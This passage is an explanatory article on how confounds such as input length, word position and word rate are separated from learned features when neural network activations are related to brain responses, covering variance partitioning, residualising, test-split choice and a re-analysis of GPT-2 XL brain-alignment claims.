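# Separating confounds from learned features when relating neural network activations to external variables

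## What a confound is and how shared variance is divided

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from the numbers inside them. Many of its results report that a quantity inside a network rises and falls with an external variable, meaning a quantity measured outside the network, such as a person's brain response to the same sentence, the correctness of an answer or a human rater's score. The network may have captured what the researcher has in mind, or both quantities may depend on a third, such as the length of the text, and would move together whatever else the network had learned. Statisticians call this third quantity a confound. The two most common ways to deal with a confound are to divide the explained variance between it and the network, and to subtract its influence before testing whether the two quantities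 are related.

### Activations, learned features and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define activations by treating the input as layer zero. Each later layer applies a trained function to the previous layer's vector of numbers, and the last layer gives the output. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. An activation is the vector for one input or token at one layer.

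Single entries of that vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, or other components, that have a clearer meaning. A learned feature is a direction or component that an unsupervised method finds. A person or a language model then looks at the texts on which the feature is active and gives it a name, such as "politeness" or "French text". Papers call many different things features. Joshi and colleagues' list includes single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits.

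The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is currently the most common method for finding learned features. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of feature strengths φ(*a*), most of them zero, and its decoder ψ rebuilds the activation from that list. Training looks for the encoder and decoder with the lowest average value of

‖*a* − ψ(φ(*a*))‖² + λ‖φ(*a*)‖₁

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to accuracy. The full set of features an SAE learns is called its dictionary. SAEs are motivated by the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their vectors have entries, so the features overlap and must be separated. The formula has no term for meaning or for any external variable, and Joshi and colleagues point out that quite different dictionaries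 can reach similar values of it.

A probe, by contrast, is a simple supervised model, usually linear, trained on labeled data to predict an external variable from activations. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, trained probes on the layers of four speech models to recover the acoustic properties of 27 spoken stories and the identity of each phoneme and word. For phonemes and words, the probes on every layer outperformed a rule that always guesses the most frequent answer. When the label has two values, the usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A high score shows that the information can be read out of the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

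### Two directions of analysis

Most studies predict the external variable from the activations. In brain research, the result is called an encoding model. Vaidya and colleagues scanned the brains of six people while they listened to more than five hours of stories. For each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), they fitted a ridge regression to predict the voxel's response from the speech model's activations. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They then tested the fit on a ten-minute story not used in the fitting. Learned features can replace raw activations in this procedure, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026).

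The opposite analysis predicts the strength of one learned feature from external variables, such as a label, a rating, the name of the dataset or the length of the text. In automatic description, for example, a language model writes a short description of the feature, and the researcher checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new text.

With a single feature and a single external variable, the direction of prediction makes no difference, since the squared correlation is the same both ways. It matters with many features, because a thousand of them together may predict a rating well even when the rating explains almost none of the variance in any one of them. Predicting the rating well from the features is therefore weak evidence about what a particular feature responds to.

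### What a claimed link assumes

Both directions yield associations, which are the lowest level on a scale that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks. The effects of interventions are the next level, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened for one particular input had something been different. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. Claiming that the layer computes refusal requires more evidence, because earlier layers might carry some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, which would explain the same data equally well.

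To get from the association to the stronger claim, a researcher has to rule out any such rival or assume there is none. The data must make it possible to rule one out. If every change of sentiment in a set of texts comes with a change of topic, any method that learns from those texts will recover a blend of the two that it cannot separate. For an SAE feature, the researcher also has to assume that another equally good dictionary would have contained the same feature. Anyone who uses the link on new text assumes that it holds there too.

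These assumptions often go unstated. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They present the study as a pilot. The figure depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

In studies that compare a language model's activations with a listener's brain responses, the text causes both. Any correlation between them therefore depends on some property of the text, and the dispute is over which one. If sentence length would produce the same correlation, the correlation alone doesn't show that the network and the brain share a representation of meaning.

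### Confounds, mediators and proxies

*An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) gives the textbook definition of a confound as a variable that influences two others and does not lie on the causal path from one to the other. A slightly wider definition is more useful for neural networks, where a confound is a quantity that is related to both the activations and the external variable and can produce a link between them.

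Input length is the example of a confound throughout. Suppose a learned feature in a language model is stronger on programming tasks that take programmers more time. The researcher would like to conclude that the feature tracks task complexity.

Length is a confound if the feature grows with the number of tokens, because a longer description also takes more time to read. The feature and the minutes would then be correlated even if all the tasks were equally complex.

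A mediator is a quantity through which one variable affects another, and length is one if complexity acts through it. Complex tasks need longer descriptions, which take longer to read, so removing length also removes part of the effect of complexity on the minutes. According to *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), controlling for a mediator can be appropriate when the goal is to measure the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediator, but is wrong when the goal is to measure the total effect.

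Length may also be only a proxy for something that nobody measured. Perhaps reading time has a negligible effect, and complexity causes the whole effect while length only correlates with it.

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, state that the first two cases, mediation and confounding, are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds. In both, the link weakens when the third variable enters the analysis. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, gives an example from epidemiology. Body weight may lie on the path from exercise to heart disease, but a heavy person may also exercise less. If a study measures weight and exercise at the same time, researchers cannot use the data to distinguish the two explanations. VanderWeele suggests using a measurement of weight taken before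 the exercise.

Time order also helps distinguish confounds from mediators in networks. The prompt is complete before the network computes anything, so no activation can affect the prompt's length. Answer length is harder to classify, because an activation at the fiftieth token of an answer depends on the forty-nine tokens before it and also affects how soon the answer ends. Answer length can therefore be both a confound and a mediator in the same dataset.

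Controlling for a noisy proxy leaves part of the confound in place. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought the correlation to −0.02, as it should. People's ratings of how hot it felt had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the actual temperature. Controlling for these ratings instead lowered the correlation only to 0.33, and a spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

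More data makes this worse. In one of their settings, with 30,000 observations and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists normally accept, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time. Studies of activations often have far more observations than that. A token count measures length almost perfectly, so length is easy to control for, but it is a poor measure of complexity, and a researcher who uses it to control for complexity should expect some of complexity's effect to remain.

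Most recurring confounds in work on neural networks have one of three origins. Some are properties of the input, such as its length, format or vocabulary, or the position of a word in it. Others come from the data source. If all the examples of one label come from one dataset and all the examples of another label come from a second, a probe can succeed by detecting which dataset an example came from. The rest are artefacts of how the feature extractor was trained. If two concepts always appeared together in an SAE's training data, the SAE may learn a single feature for both, and a later correlation between that feature and either concept then reflects the SAE's training data as much as the network.

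### Variance explained and the two-set partition

To compare activations with a suspected confound, researchers need a common measure of how well each predicts. The usual one is R², the share of an outcome's variance that a model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the observed outcome, *ŷ* the model's prediction and *ȳ* the average outcome. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. The sums should run over held-out data, meaning cases not used to fit the model, because a regression with a thousand inputs can fit noise in its training data. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) had speech-model vectors of 1,024 to 1,280 numbers and only 7,200 time points of brain recording. They cut the recording into five continuous stretches,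 fitted a model to four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each stretch had been tested. R² on held-out data is negative when the predictions are worse than predicting the average, and they set negative values to zero.

Now take two sets of predictors. Set A holds the activations, and set B holds the suspected confounds. A model that receives only set B is called a baseline model. The researcher fits three models, one on A, one on B and one on both together, and obtains R²(A), R²(B) and R²(AB). If the variance that the joint model explains consists of a part that only A can explain, a part that only B can explain and a part that either can explain, then R²(A) is the first part plus the shared part, R²(B) is the second plus the shared part, and R²(AB) is the sum of all three. Solving for the parts gives

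unique A = R²(AB) − R²(B)

unique B = R²(AB) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(AB)

Suppose the activations alone give R²(A) = 0.30, the confounds alone give R²(B) = 0.25, and both together give R²(AB) = 0.40. The activations uniquely explain 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 of the variance, the confounds uniquely explain 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and the shared variance is 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15. These three parts add up to 0.40, and neither set explains the remaining 0.60. The confounds also explain half of the variance that the activations explain on their own (0.15 out of 0.30).

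The method is widely used. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) applies it within a single video model to separate the variance in visual cortex explained by the model's representation of the video already observed from the variance explained by its representation of the video being generated. However, correlated predictors can inflate the joint model's score, and with it the unique parts, through an effect called suppression (*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, 2025). The shared part can also come out negative, and the number of parts grows quickly with more than two sets of predictors.

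### Why the shared part belongs to neither set

Swapping A and B in the formula leaves the shared 0.15 unchanged, so the formula gives no basis for crediting it to either the activations or the confounds. This holds even though the activations do predict that variance and the confounds may seem the simpler explanation.

At least two explanations could produce a shared part of 0.15 in the programming tasks. The activations may encode length, with length alone adding minutes. Or they may encode complexity, which adds the minutes and is correlated with length. Only different data or knowledge from outside the regression can distinguish between these explanations.

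Researchers interpret shared variance differently depending on what they set out to show. Shimizu and colleagues compared speech models with six sets of interpretable descriptions of the sound, from its spectrum to yes-or-no questions about each word's meaning. These descriptions could account for most of the brain variance that the speech models explained. The researchers interpreted this overlap as the reason the models predict the brain. If they had claimed that the models contain something beyond familiar properties of speech, the same overlap would have been evidence against that claim.

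A cautious report of the worked example would therefore put the activations' contribution between 0.15, their unique part, and 0.30, everything they explain. Even the lower figure may be too high, because a confound that the researcher left out of set B, or measured badly, can end up in the unique part of A and be mistaken for a finding. If set B contains a mediator, the unique part leaves out some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

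### Residualising

The second tool removes the confound first. To residualise a variable is to predict it from the confounds and keep only the part not predicted, which statisticians call the residual. Take five programming tasks, with made-up numbers:

| Length (hundreds of tokens) | Feature strength | Minutes spent | Both as predicted from length | Feature residual | Minutes residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
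| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The feature and the minutes correlate at 0.88, which would count as a strong result in most papers. A straight-line fit on length happens to give the same predictions for both, three units for every hundred tokens. Subtracting these predictions leaves the residuals in the last two columns. Their row-by-row products are −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2, which sum to zero, so the correlation of the residuals is exactly zero.

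The partition gives the same answer. On these five rows (too few to hold any out), the feature alone has an R² of 0.78, length alone has 0.87, and the two together still have 0.87. The feature explains no unique variance, and all of its 0.78 is shared with length.

Some researchers residualise both sides, as *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does with a model's representation and the brain response before predicting one from the other. Others residualise only one side. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) argues that the results should in principle agree, since a property that has been completely removed from either side can no longer contribute to the match. They do agree in the table, because the feature residual also has a correlation of zero with the original minutes. When some correlation remains,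 its size can differ between the two versions, so researchers have to specify which one they used. In practice, they also fit the regression on length to the training cases only.

Subtracting a fitted straight line removes only the linear part of a relation. In this example, the minutes are an exact function of length that curves upwards, so their residuals in the table form a U, high for the shortest and longest tasks and low in the middle. A second feature that followed the *square* of the length would still correlate perfectly with the minutes after both were residualised, even though length fully explained the correlation. Adding squared length to the confounds would reveal this. A confound can therefore still affect the result if it enters the regression in the wrong form, much as it can if it is badly measured.

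The zero in the table also doesn't show what the first feature responds to. It would be zero if the feature counted tokens, but it could also be zero if the feature tracked complexity and complexity rose in step with length across the tasks. To tell these apart, a researcher needs long, easy tasks and short, hard ones.

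## Brain responses to text: word position, word rate and the choice of test data

The most cited claim of a match between language models and the human brain comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. They gave 43 language models the texts that volunteers had read or heard during brain recordings, and fitted an encoding model to predict the recorded responses from each network's activations. GPT-2 XL predicted the responses best, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally predicted the responses better too. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings. They attribute much of the match to the choice of test data and to two simple properties of the texts: the position of a word or sentence, and the number of words presented at a time.

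### The 2021 claim and its data

For each model, Schrimpf and colleagues correlated the predicted responses with the actual responses to held-out text. They divided this correlation by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the noise in the recordings. GPT-2 XL reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and 32% on a third. The ceilings were between 0.17 and 0.32, so even a score of 100% meant a modest correlation.

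Across models, the score correlated at 0.44 with how well a model predicted the next word. It did not correlate with performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, as GPT-2 XL is. They also tested untrained networks, with random weights. Untrained GPT-2 XL still averaged about 51%, which suggested to them that the match comes partly from the transformer architecture itself, which GPT-2 and most other current language models use.

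The three datasets are small:

| Dataset | Participants | Task | Responses per recording site | Recording sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | Read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time | 243 to 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | Read 52 eight-word sentences, one word at a time, with electrodes on the brain's surface | 416 words | 97 electrodes |
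| Blank2014 | 5 | Listened to eight stories in an fMRI scanner | 1,317 two-second intervals | 60 regions |

Pereira2018 combines two experiments, one with nine participants and 384 sentences and one with six participants and 243 sentences. Some people took part in both.

Both teams analysed only the brain's language network. The original experimenters had located it in each person with a separate task, keeping the sites that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase objected to this restriction in his *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), which discusses a preprint of the re-analysis. He argued that the task favours sites that respond strongly to every sentence, whereas an encoding model needs sites whose response differs between sentences. Simple baselines might therefore do unusually well in the sites that remain.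 Hadidi and colleagues list this among the limitations of the published version. Their results hold for these sites but may not hold for the rest of the cortex.

### Autocorrelation and the choice of test data

A series of measurements is autocorrelated if values close together in time resemble each other. Brain recordings are autocorrelated partly because of what the person is reading and partly for reasons unrelated to the text. For example, the fMRI signal follows blood oxygen, which rises and falls over several seconds, and a participant may be more alert during one passage than the next.

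This matters when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. With shuffled splits, they assign each sentence at random, so the first and third sentences of a passage may be in the training set while the second is in the test set. With contiguous splits, they hold out whole passages, sentences or stories, so that every test response is separated in time from the training responses.

According to Hadidi and colleagues, the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits. Schrimpf's team had checked that the training and test texts shared few words and phrases, but two sentences with no words in common can still be presented eight seconds apart in the scanner. A model can predict the response to the second sentence by averaging the responses to its neighbours, without any information about what the sentence means.

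Most of the field avoids shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that used them, only one of which clearly reported doing so. Seven of the eight used the datasets in the table. Among 28 language studies of other brain datasets, they found only one that used shuffled splits. Nastase called the criticism of shuffled splits unequivocally correct, but was more worried that readers would extend it to the many studies that had held out their test data properly.

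Shuffled splits inflate scores on other datasets too. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared shuffled and contiguous splits in *LITcoder*, a software library for encoding models, using two larger sets of recordings from people listening to stories. Contiguous splits gave substantially lower scores, and removing the samples next to the boundary between training and test data lowered them further.

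### A baseline without language

To find out how high a score autocorrelation alone could produce, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline model called the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model, or OASM. They started with a table that has one row and one column for each sentence, with a 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and zeros elsewhere. They then smoothed the values within each passage, so that sentences close together received similar rows. For two passages of three sentences each, with made-up smoothing weights, the result looks like this:

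| Passage and sentence | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1, sentence 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 1, sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 1, sentence 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 2, sentence 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Passage 2, sentence 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage 2, sentence 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

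The table contains none of the text's words. Suppose a voxel was unusually active throughout passage 1, and a shuffled split puts only the second sentence of that passage in the test data. The regression learns from the first and third sentences to give columns 1 to 3 positive weights. The second sentence has its largest values in the same columns, so the regression correctly predicts a high response.

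Suppose a contiguous split holds out all of passage 2. Columns 4 to 6 are zero in every training row, so the regression cannot learn their weights. Columns 1 to 3 are zero in every test row. The regression therefore makes the same prediction for all three test sentences and explains none of the differences between them. OASM scores zero on contiguous splits by construction, and any score it gets on shuffled splits comes from training and test data being close together.

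On shuffled splits, OASM predicted the brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. This held for ordinary and ridge regression, and for three ways of reducing GPT-2 XL's token vectors to one vector per brain measurement: taking the last token, the average or the sum. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 smoothing widths for OASM to match GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, so both models had the same number of chances to find a good fit.

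GPT-2 XL was never significantly better than OASM. This is weak evidence on its own, because with five participants the test can reach significance only if GPT-2 XL scores higher in all five. The scores themselves are better evidence, because OASM has no access to the text and should have scored far below GPT-2 XL.

Two models can reach the same score by predicting different parts of the variance, so Hadidi and colleagues also fitted OASM and GPT-2 XL together. OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50% in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% in Blank2014. The figure may be lower for Fedorenko2016 because it was recorded with electrodes, which follow brain activity much faster than fMRI and probably give a less autocorrelated signal.

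Some of the variance that OASM predicts may still come from language. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so the brain may respond to them similarly because of what they mean. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, with shuffled splits, this variance cannot be separated from the rest in these datasets. High scores on shuffled splits are therefore not evidence of a shared representation of meaning, though they are compatible with one.

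### Layers and model rankings after the change

Shuffling raised some scores more than others, which changed the comparisons between layers and between models. In Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL predicted the brain best on shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best on contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. In Blank2014, the correlation was also negative for two of the three ways of combining tokens, while in Fedorenko2016 it was positive, between 0.52 and 0.61.

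*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, had already reported the reversal. Feghhi and colleagues also noticed that the scores Schrimpf and colleagues had released for Pereira2018 were highest in the early and late layers, but the figure in their original article showed a different pattern. Feghhi and colleagues could not find out why.

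Hadidi and colleagues also repeated the comparison between models, using 36 of the original 43 and eight newer ones. In the 2021 study, unidirectional transformers such as GPT-2, which process each token using only the text before it, had outperformed bidirectional ones, which also use the text after it. This advantage disappeared with contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model. On Pereira2018, unidirectional models were significantly better in 51% of the pairwise comparisons when only the last token was used, as in the 2021 study, but in fewer than 10% when tokens were averaged or summed.

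The central result, the correlation between next-word prediction and fit to the brain, now depended on two of the 36 original models. Both were static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, and they predicted both the next word and brain responses poorly. The correlation was significant in all three datasets when these two models were included, but in none when it was computed over only the 34 models that take context into account.

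Two points far from a cloud of others can produce a correlation even if the cloud itself has no trend. Here the two points show that models with access to context do better than models without it, which nobody disputes, but not that a language model becomes more like the brain as it gets better at predicting words.

The splits had the same flaw in all three datasets, which could also explain why models that did well on one dataset did well on the others. Schrimpf and colleagues had argued from this consistency that their scores could not be quirks of one dataset. With contiguous splits and without the two static models, only one of nine comparisons between datasets still showed a significant correlation.

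Nastase replied that the result may fail here and still hold elsewhere. His main example is *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), in which Caucheteux and King analysed existing brain recordings of about a hundred people reading isolated Dutch sentences. They trained dozens of small transformers, saved each at 100 stages of training, and compared the saved models' word-prediction accuracy with their fit to the recordings. The two correlated at 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity.

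Caucheteux and King compared networks ranging from those with random weights to fully trained ones, whereas the re-analysis by Hadidi and colleagues compared finished models with each other. Caucheteux and King's relation between prediction accuracy and brain fit also no longer held at the highest accuracies. Their most accurate transformers predicted 46% of words correctly, but the best fit to the brain came at 43% for magnetoencephalography and at 32% for fMRI. Both studies would be consistent with the possibility that training improves the fit up to some level of competence and has little effect beyond it.

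Other large studies report a correlation among finished models, and Hadidi and colleagues describe the literature outside their three datasets as mixed but leaning positive. Even where the correlation holds, it may not mean that the brain predicts words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, point out that the last layers of a language model carry the most information about the next word, while layers nearer the middle usually predict the brain best. Models that predict the next word well may have learned more properties of language in general, some of which the brain also represents.

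### Position and word rate

Contiguous splits prevent a model from exploiting nearby responses, but they do nothing about properties of the text that recur from passage to passage. If the brain responds more strongly to the first sentence of every passage, a network can predict this in a passage it has never seen, provided its activations encode sentence position. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from position and word rate, the number of words presented in one measurement. They fitted its form to each dataset:

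- In Pereira2018, four numbers encode the sentence's position in the passage, with similar values for neighbouring positions, and a fifth gives its length in words.
- In Fedorenko2016, one number rises from the first word of the sentence to the last, and eight more encode the individual positions. Word rate plays no part because participants saw one word at a time.
- In Blank2014, a set of signals rises at the start of each story and then stays flat, and one further number counts the words in each two-second interval.

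By comparison, each layer of GPT-2 XL provides 1,600 numbers. On contiguous splits, the baseline still matched the static word embeddings in Pereira2018, rivalled the context-sensitive models in Fedorenko2016 and beat them in Blank2014.

Word rate was already a common control. Nastase traces it at least to a 2016 study by Alexander Huth and colleagues, in which people listened to stories, and says many fMRI studies have included it since. Word position has had less attention. Hadidi and colleagues credit a 2023 study by Richard Antonello and others with identifying the problem. Antonello's team found a positional component in the fMRI signal during the first 100 seconds of a story and removed those samples from their test data.

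### Banded ridge regression

Fitting the baseline and GPT-2 XL together is a problem for ordinary ridge regression, which uses a single number λ to set the penalty on all the weights. With 1,600 activations and a few hundred sentences, λ has to be large or the regression will fit noise. But a large λ also shrinks the weights of the five baseline numbers, and those weights may need to be large because there are so few of them.

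Banded ridge regression gives each set of predictors its own penalty. For baseline predictors *B* and activations *A*, it chooses the weights that minimise

‖*y* − *Bw*_B − *Aw*_A‖² + λ_B‖*w*_B‖² + λ_A‖*w*_A‖²

The researchers choose λ_B and λ_A separately for each voxel by trying many combinations on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. A small λ_B and a large λ_A let the regression use position freely while keeping the weights on the 1,600 activations small. In Feghhi and colleagues' method, the search also includes settings that remove one set of predictors completely.

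If an unsuitable penalty makes the joint model predict badly, GPT-2 XL appears to add less to the baseline than it really does, and the confounds appear to explain more.

### The share accounted for

Hadidi and colleagues summarise the overlap with a measure they call Ω, the share of the variance explained by a language model that the baseline explains as well:

Ω = 1 − (R²(joint) − R²(baseline)) / R²(LLM)

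The numerator is the language model's unique variance. Dividing it by all the variance the language model explains gives the unique share, and subtracting that share from 1 gives Ω, the share that the baseline also explains. For the made-up scores used earlier to illustrate the partition (0.40 jointly, 0.25 for the baseline and 0.30 for the language model), Ω is 50%. The formula works the same way if sparse autoencoder features replace the raw activations.

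Real values are much smaller. In the larger Pereira2018 experiment, Feghhi and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.0315 for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.0285 for a baseline of sentence position, sentence length and static word embeddings, and 0.0362 for the two together. GPT-2 XL's unique contribution was therefore 0.0077, less than 1% of the variance in the recordings. These averages give an Ω of 1 − 0.0077/0.0315, or about 76%. The researchers computed Ω for each participant first and then averaged, which gave 81%.

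When values are this small, it matters how noise is handled. The joint model has more predictors than the language model alone, so it can overfit and do worse on test data. If overfitting lowered the joint R² in the made-up example to 0.27, Ω would rise to 93%. When the joint model scores below the language model, Hadidi and colleagues replace the joint score with the language model's own, which is 0.30 in the example and brings Ω down to 83%. The correction doesn't apply to milder overfitting, where the joint model still beats the language model but by less than it should. They acknowledge that their method may put large models at a disadvantage for this reason.

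Nastase raised a related concern about negative scores and asked how many voxels were affected. The preprint set every negative R² to zero before averaging over voxels, as Feghhi and colleagues had done. If one voxel has an R² of 0.05 and another −0.05, their average is zero, but after clipping it is 0.025. A model that predicts half the voxels worse than their mean response would could then appear to have some success. In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues average over each participant's voxels first and clip only the participant's mean, so positive and negative scores can cancel out.

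These are the results with contiguous splits:

| Dataset | Baseline | Ω for trained GPT-2 XL | Sites where adding GPT-2 XL significantly improved prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Position, word rate and GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | Position | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Position and word rate | nearly 100% | none of 60 regions |

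Three other language models gave similar results. The percentages in the last column probably understate how widely GPT-2 XL contributes, because a small improvement in a noisy voxel can easily miss significance after correcting for thousands of tests. In Pereira2018, GPT-2 XL still predicted the responses significantly better than the baseline across the ten participants for two of the three ways of combining tokens.

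The baseline in the first row contains information about word meaning, because GloVe is a static word embedding. Feghhi and colleagues added their predictors one set at a time. Position and length accounted for 39% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one Pereira2018 experiment and 61% in the other. Adding static word embeddings raised these figures to 81% and 90%. Context therefore contributes little in this dataset, and much of the match may come from the meanings of individual words.

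Word meaning is itself hard to separate from position and word rate in Pereira2018. Those two properties accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained. They also accounted for over 80% of the variance explained by a representation of sentence structure, which the researchers built by averaging GPT-2 XL's activations over sentences with the same grammar but different content words. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that the dataset is poorly suited to finding out which aspects of language drive the match between model activations and brain responses.

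The figure for Blank2014 is the least informative. The baseline accounts for nearly all of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in this dataset, but GPT-2 XL explained almost none on contiguous splits, so the denominator of Ω is close to zero and the ratio is unstable. Feghhi and colleagues found no region that GPT-2 XL predicted significantly better than a constant did.

In Fedorenko2016, word position may be a proxy for the process that the encoding model is supposed to detect. The researchers who made these recordings had found that activity in many electrodes rises from word to word as a reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Word position will predict this rise even if the growing meaning causes it. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the responses reflect position, linguistic content that changes with position, or both. An Ω of over 80% shows that the data do not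 require anything more complex than position, but it does not show that GPT-2 XL and the brain share only position. Sentences whose meaning becomes clear at different points would help to separate position from meaning. Researchers continue to use the dataset as a benchmark, for example in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026).

Longer and more varied texts may leave more for a language model to explain. On three story-listening datasets, Binhuraib and colleagues found that language models predicted the language network better than word rate, static embeddings or speech models did. But they compared the scores of separate models and did not include position among the baselines or calculate how much of the variance overlapped, so the size of Ω on such data is still unknown.

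### The untrained network

The result is clearer for untrained GPT-2 XL, which has random weights. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance it explained in each of the three datasets. Adding the network to a baseline of these two features did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or region. This baseline did not include GloVe, so word meaning cannot account for the overlap.

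Feghhi and colleagues explain how an untrained network can encode these two properties. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position in the text. Before training, these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so sentences at the same position in different passages have similar activations.

The sum of a sentence's token vectors reflects its length because of GELU, a function in the network's first layer that turns numbers centred on zero into numbers with a positive average. This gives every token's vector a small positive shift. When researchers sum the vectors, the shifts add up, so longer sentences get larger totals.

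As a control for their untrained networks, Schrimpf and colleagues replaced the network with random word vectors of the same size, which predicted less than 15% of the explainable signal on average. They concluded that a large number of dimensions was not enough to produce the match. But each word had the same vector wherever it appeared, so the control removed position along with the architecture and could not show which of the two had produced the untrained networks' higher score. Untrained networks are still useful as a control in other work, including tests of sparse autoencoders, but a score above chance is informative only after researchers have tested whether simple properties of the input explain it.

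## Groups of learned features: semantic features in the cortex and a robot policy

The re-analysis of GPT-2 XL treated all the activations of a layer as one set of predictors. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead sort the learned features into groups and measure how much of the brain response each group predicts. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, published in May 2026, does this for GPT-2 XL. Its main conclusions are that features for meaning account for most of the match between the model and the brain, and that features for different kinds of meaning predict responses in different regions of the cortex.

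### Sorting the features

The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL. For each feature, they gave GPT-4 the twenty tokens on which it was most active, with a few words of context, and asked for a short description and one of five labels:

- Semantic features respond to tokens that share an aspect of meaning. One was active on "sad", "joy" and "furious".
- Syntactic features respond to a grammatical role, such as the relative pronouns "who" and "which".
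- Lexical features respond to the form of a word, such as the endings "-ment" and "-ness".
- Prediction features rise and fall with the model's uncertainty about the next word (a correlation above 0.5).
- Other features have no consistent pattern.

Two graduate students then checked 500 of the labels at layer 24, 100 from each category. According to the study's text, they disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the features overall and 11% of those it had labeled semantic, but the rates calculated from its table of disagreements are 21% and 18%.

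To test how much such errors matter, the researchers randomly changed some labels and repeated the analysis. With 20% of labels changed, the semantic features' unique variance fell from 0.048 to 0.035, but they still ranked first. Random errors make the groups more alike, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A systematic error would be more serious. GPT-4 bases its labels only on the tokens where a feature is strongest, so it might label a feature semantic because those tokens are mostly nouns and verbs. Labels from a second language model, Claude 3 Opus, largely matched GPT-4's on a sample of 200 features, but the researchers acknowledge that the two models could share a bias.

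### The random baselines

The brain data came from eight people who listened to 27 stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers tested each encoding model on whole stories held out from fitting, which avoids the problem of shuffled splits. At layer 24, the predictions from all the features correlated with the responses at 0.304 on average, compared with 0.285 for the semantic features alone.

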